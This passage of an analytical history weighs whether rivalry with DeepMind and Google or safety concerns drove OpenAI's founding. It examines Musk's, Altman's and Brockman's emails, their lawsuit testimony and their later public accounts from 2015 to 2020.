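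Even in this exchange, Musk gave another reason. He called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and wrote that "action should follow belief". On 23 November he told Brockman that he also liked the name "Freeman", after the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, because it suggested "maximum freedom of action for humanity". Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reprints that email, which doesn't mention DeepMind. Musk's side submitted the November emails as evidence, according to Digital Today, and presumably chose ones that suited him. But he wrote them more than eight years before the lawsuit, so he didn't write them to persuade a jury.

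Brockman's tone was different when he sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement on 22 November. He hoped that they would "enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely and make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". This is the clearest statement against the view that OpenAI was founded out of rivalry, but he was describing how to present the laboratory to researchers he wanted to hire. He also thought neutrality was the best way to become a leading institution.

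Musk approved of the draft less than two hours later. He seems to have taken neutrality to mean that the announcement should not revolve around Y Combinator. In the same reply he justified the $1 billion figure by pointing to "what Google or Facebook are spending". Google owned DeepMind at the time.

By OpenAI's launch on 11 December, the rivalry with DeepMind was open. That morning Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it". He had heard that its people were "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes" and offered to call anyone who was wavering. An hour later Altman reported that the team felt great and was saying "bring on the deepmind offers". After the announcement, Musk wrote to the staff that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned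 by a ridiculous margin" by organizations they knew well.

These messages are good evidence that both men saw DeepMind as an enemy on launch day, but much weaker evidence of why they started OpenAI. The founders had been planning it for more than six months by then, and Altman was reacting to a rumor about what DeepMind would do to it.

### Whether safety and rivalry conflict

In May 2015, Altman wanted to compete with Google because he was worried about safety. If nobody can stop AGI, it matters a great deal who builds it, and somebody who distrusts the leader has a reason to compete. Beating Google was how he proposed to make AI safe, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate motives.

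Anyone can reason this way. Reuters (2025) reported that people who know Hassabis think he sees himself as the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, while other leading researchers and entrepreneurs think the same of themselves. If they all act on that belief, they end up in a race, and each has less time for the precautions that were supposed to justify joining it. A safety board whose approval is also required, or a policy of neutral collaboration, becomes harder to keep once a competitor is close.

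The founders also did not all want the same thing. Musk feared DeepMind and, increasingly, Hassabis, while Altman wrote about Google, and Brockman at least wanted to avoid talking about any company's victory. Without DeepMind, Altman would probably still have proposed a laboratory, because Google had another strong AI group in Google Brain, but it is much less clear that Musk would have paid for it.

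Nando de Freitas, who had reported directly to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of what OpenAI's founders wrote about the company "absolute rubbish", according to a November 2024 article in The Decoder. He said that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to do good with AI, and had opened their laboratories to the people who were now denouncing them. He had his own reputation to protect, but he may be right. That would not change the answer about motive, because the founders could have started OpenAI out of a mistaken fear of DeepMind.

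### Musk's earlier dealings with DeepMind

Musk was worried about DeepMind before Google bought it. He met Hassabis in 2012 and, according to the usual account, Hassabis told him that a dangerous AI could follow human colonists to Mars. Musk then invested in DeepMind. He said in a 2014 television interview that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit.

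Musk then tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and in 2015 he had a seat on its safety board. OpenAI therefore looks like another attempt to gain some influence over a technology that frightened him, after he had tried investing in the leading company and buying it. This makes the rivalry account more plausible, but it complicates Fortune's version, in which the sale to Google frightened him into action, because he was worried before the sale and was still involved with DeepMind in the year he helped found its competitor.

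### What Musk and Brockman said later

Musk's *Verified First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman sold him the idea of a nonprofit that would be "a meaningful counterweight to Google's DeepMind" and would decentralize its technology by making it open source. The plaintiff swears to the facts in a verified complaint, so it counts for more than ordinary advocacy. But Musk's case needed Altman to have made him a promise, and the 2015 emails only partly support this. Altman did propose the laboratory and the nonprofit, but he did not promise to open-source everything. In June he wrote that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to release and what to keep back. Until launch day, the talk of opposing DeepMind came from Musk.

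Musk's counterweight story predates his lawsuit. He used the word "counterweight" in a private email in February 2018, and Fortune (2023) reported that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2023 that he had imagined OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit counterweight to Google. He first sued almost four months after that interview. He repeated the account in July 2026, two months after the jury had rejected his case. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, and that this may have had the opposite effect. His ownership of xAI gives him a stake in all these public statements, but his account has been consistent.

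Musk's account of what prompted him to start OpenAI is less reliable. On the first day of his testimony, he told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, a Google co-founder who then ran the company, meant someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Musk said Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and did not take the danger seriously.

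The argument almost certainly happened. The New York Times (2023) spoke to two guests at Musk's 2015 birthday party, where it places the quarrel. But Musk's birthday is 28 June, and he had already written "Agree on all" to Altman's plan on 24 June, so a quarrel at the party probably came too late to be the reason for OpenAI. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the argument in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, but Musk then started no laboratory for two years. Musk has also described a series of late-night conversations at Page's house, and a disagreement that went on for years is a more believable cause than one insult.

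Musk has also given two accounts of how the friendship ended. He told The New York Times that the insult was "the last straw". In his September 2025 deposition, which PC Gamer quotes, he said Page stopped being his friend because OpenAI recruited Sutskever. Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done everything they could to keep Sutskever, who went back and forth several times before agreeing to leave. The second account is better supported, because the emails from launch day show how anxious Musk was about Sutskever's answer. But that break resulted from the founding of OpenAI, so it can't have caused it.

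Musk's memory of these years is also unreliable on points that can be checked. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, more than double the $38 million he stated in his testimony.

Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years. According to The Verge, he recalled a dinner about AI with Altman and Musk where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" The article doesn't say when the dinner took place. Brockman was a defendant, and he acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI might be worth more than $20 billion. It suited him to portray Musk as obsessed with a competitor, but the old emails support his account on this point.

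The fear of Google was useful to both sides in court. Musk could cite it as an unselfish reason for having funded OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that Musk was so desperate to catch DeepMind that he would have accepted a for-profit company to do it. Neither side had much reason to tell the jury that the rivalry had been exaggerated, so their agreement about it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Falling behind, 2016 to 2018

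Musk's fear grew after the launch. In another email to Brockman and Sutskever, he called a dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming". He wrote that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl and OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl, a TV show in which puppies play on a miniature football field. The Verge places the dinner before OpenAI's founding but gives only the year, 2016, for the Puppy Bowl line. If the dinner came first, Musk's alarm is some evidence of why he wanted a laboratory, although he was describing it later, to make his colleagues work harder.

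Musk still had the original purpose in mind. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

In December Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people there felt less urgency. He had also questioned the structure before OpenAI's launch, telling Altman on 20 November 2015 that an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. His concern then was not DeepMind but the incentives created by paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock.

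The dispute over money and control followed in 2017. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a share table for a for-profit OpenAI that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. Brockman had told Zilis that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about having between 50 and 60%. In August Musk's money manager withheld Musk's usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. Besides DeepMind, another argument for changing course was China, which Musk had warned in July would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. The founders quarreled in September, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

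Musk was alarmed again in January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, told him that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy then estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were around $250 million, not counting computing power, and suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk endorsed the suggestion, though he thought that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

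Counting papers is a poor way to measure who is close to AGI, as Karpathy partly admitted when he called the count imperfect. In 2017 and 2018, Musk proposed to counter DeepMind first with a company in which he would hold the majority, and then with a merger into a company he already ran. He may have believed that nobody else could raise enough money, but his fear of DeepMind always seemed to lead to proposals that gave him more control.

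Musk left the board in February 2018. Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said yes, and that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. On 16 February she pleaded with him to do something about Hassabis, writing that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way" and suggested they talk by phone. The Verge describes Zilis as an OpenAI board member at the time, but her emails show she was still discussing whether to join the board that spring.

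In November Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and would try to build one through Tesla. On 26 December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Altman asked to meet to discuss how to raise the number. Musk answered with his rule of thumb from February 2016, "always overestimate competitors", so the 0% should be discounted in the same way as his estimate then.

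Musk's forecast looks terrible now, with Axios describing Google in August 2026 as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the forecast was conditional, and OpenAI met the condition by raising billions from Microsoft. In October 2020, after Musk complained publicly about that partnership, Altman defended it in a text to him by repeating Musk's own argument that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".
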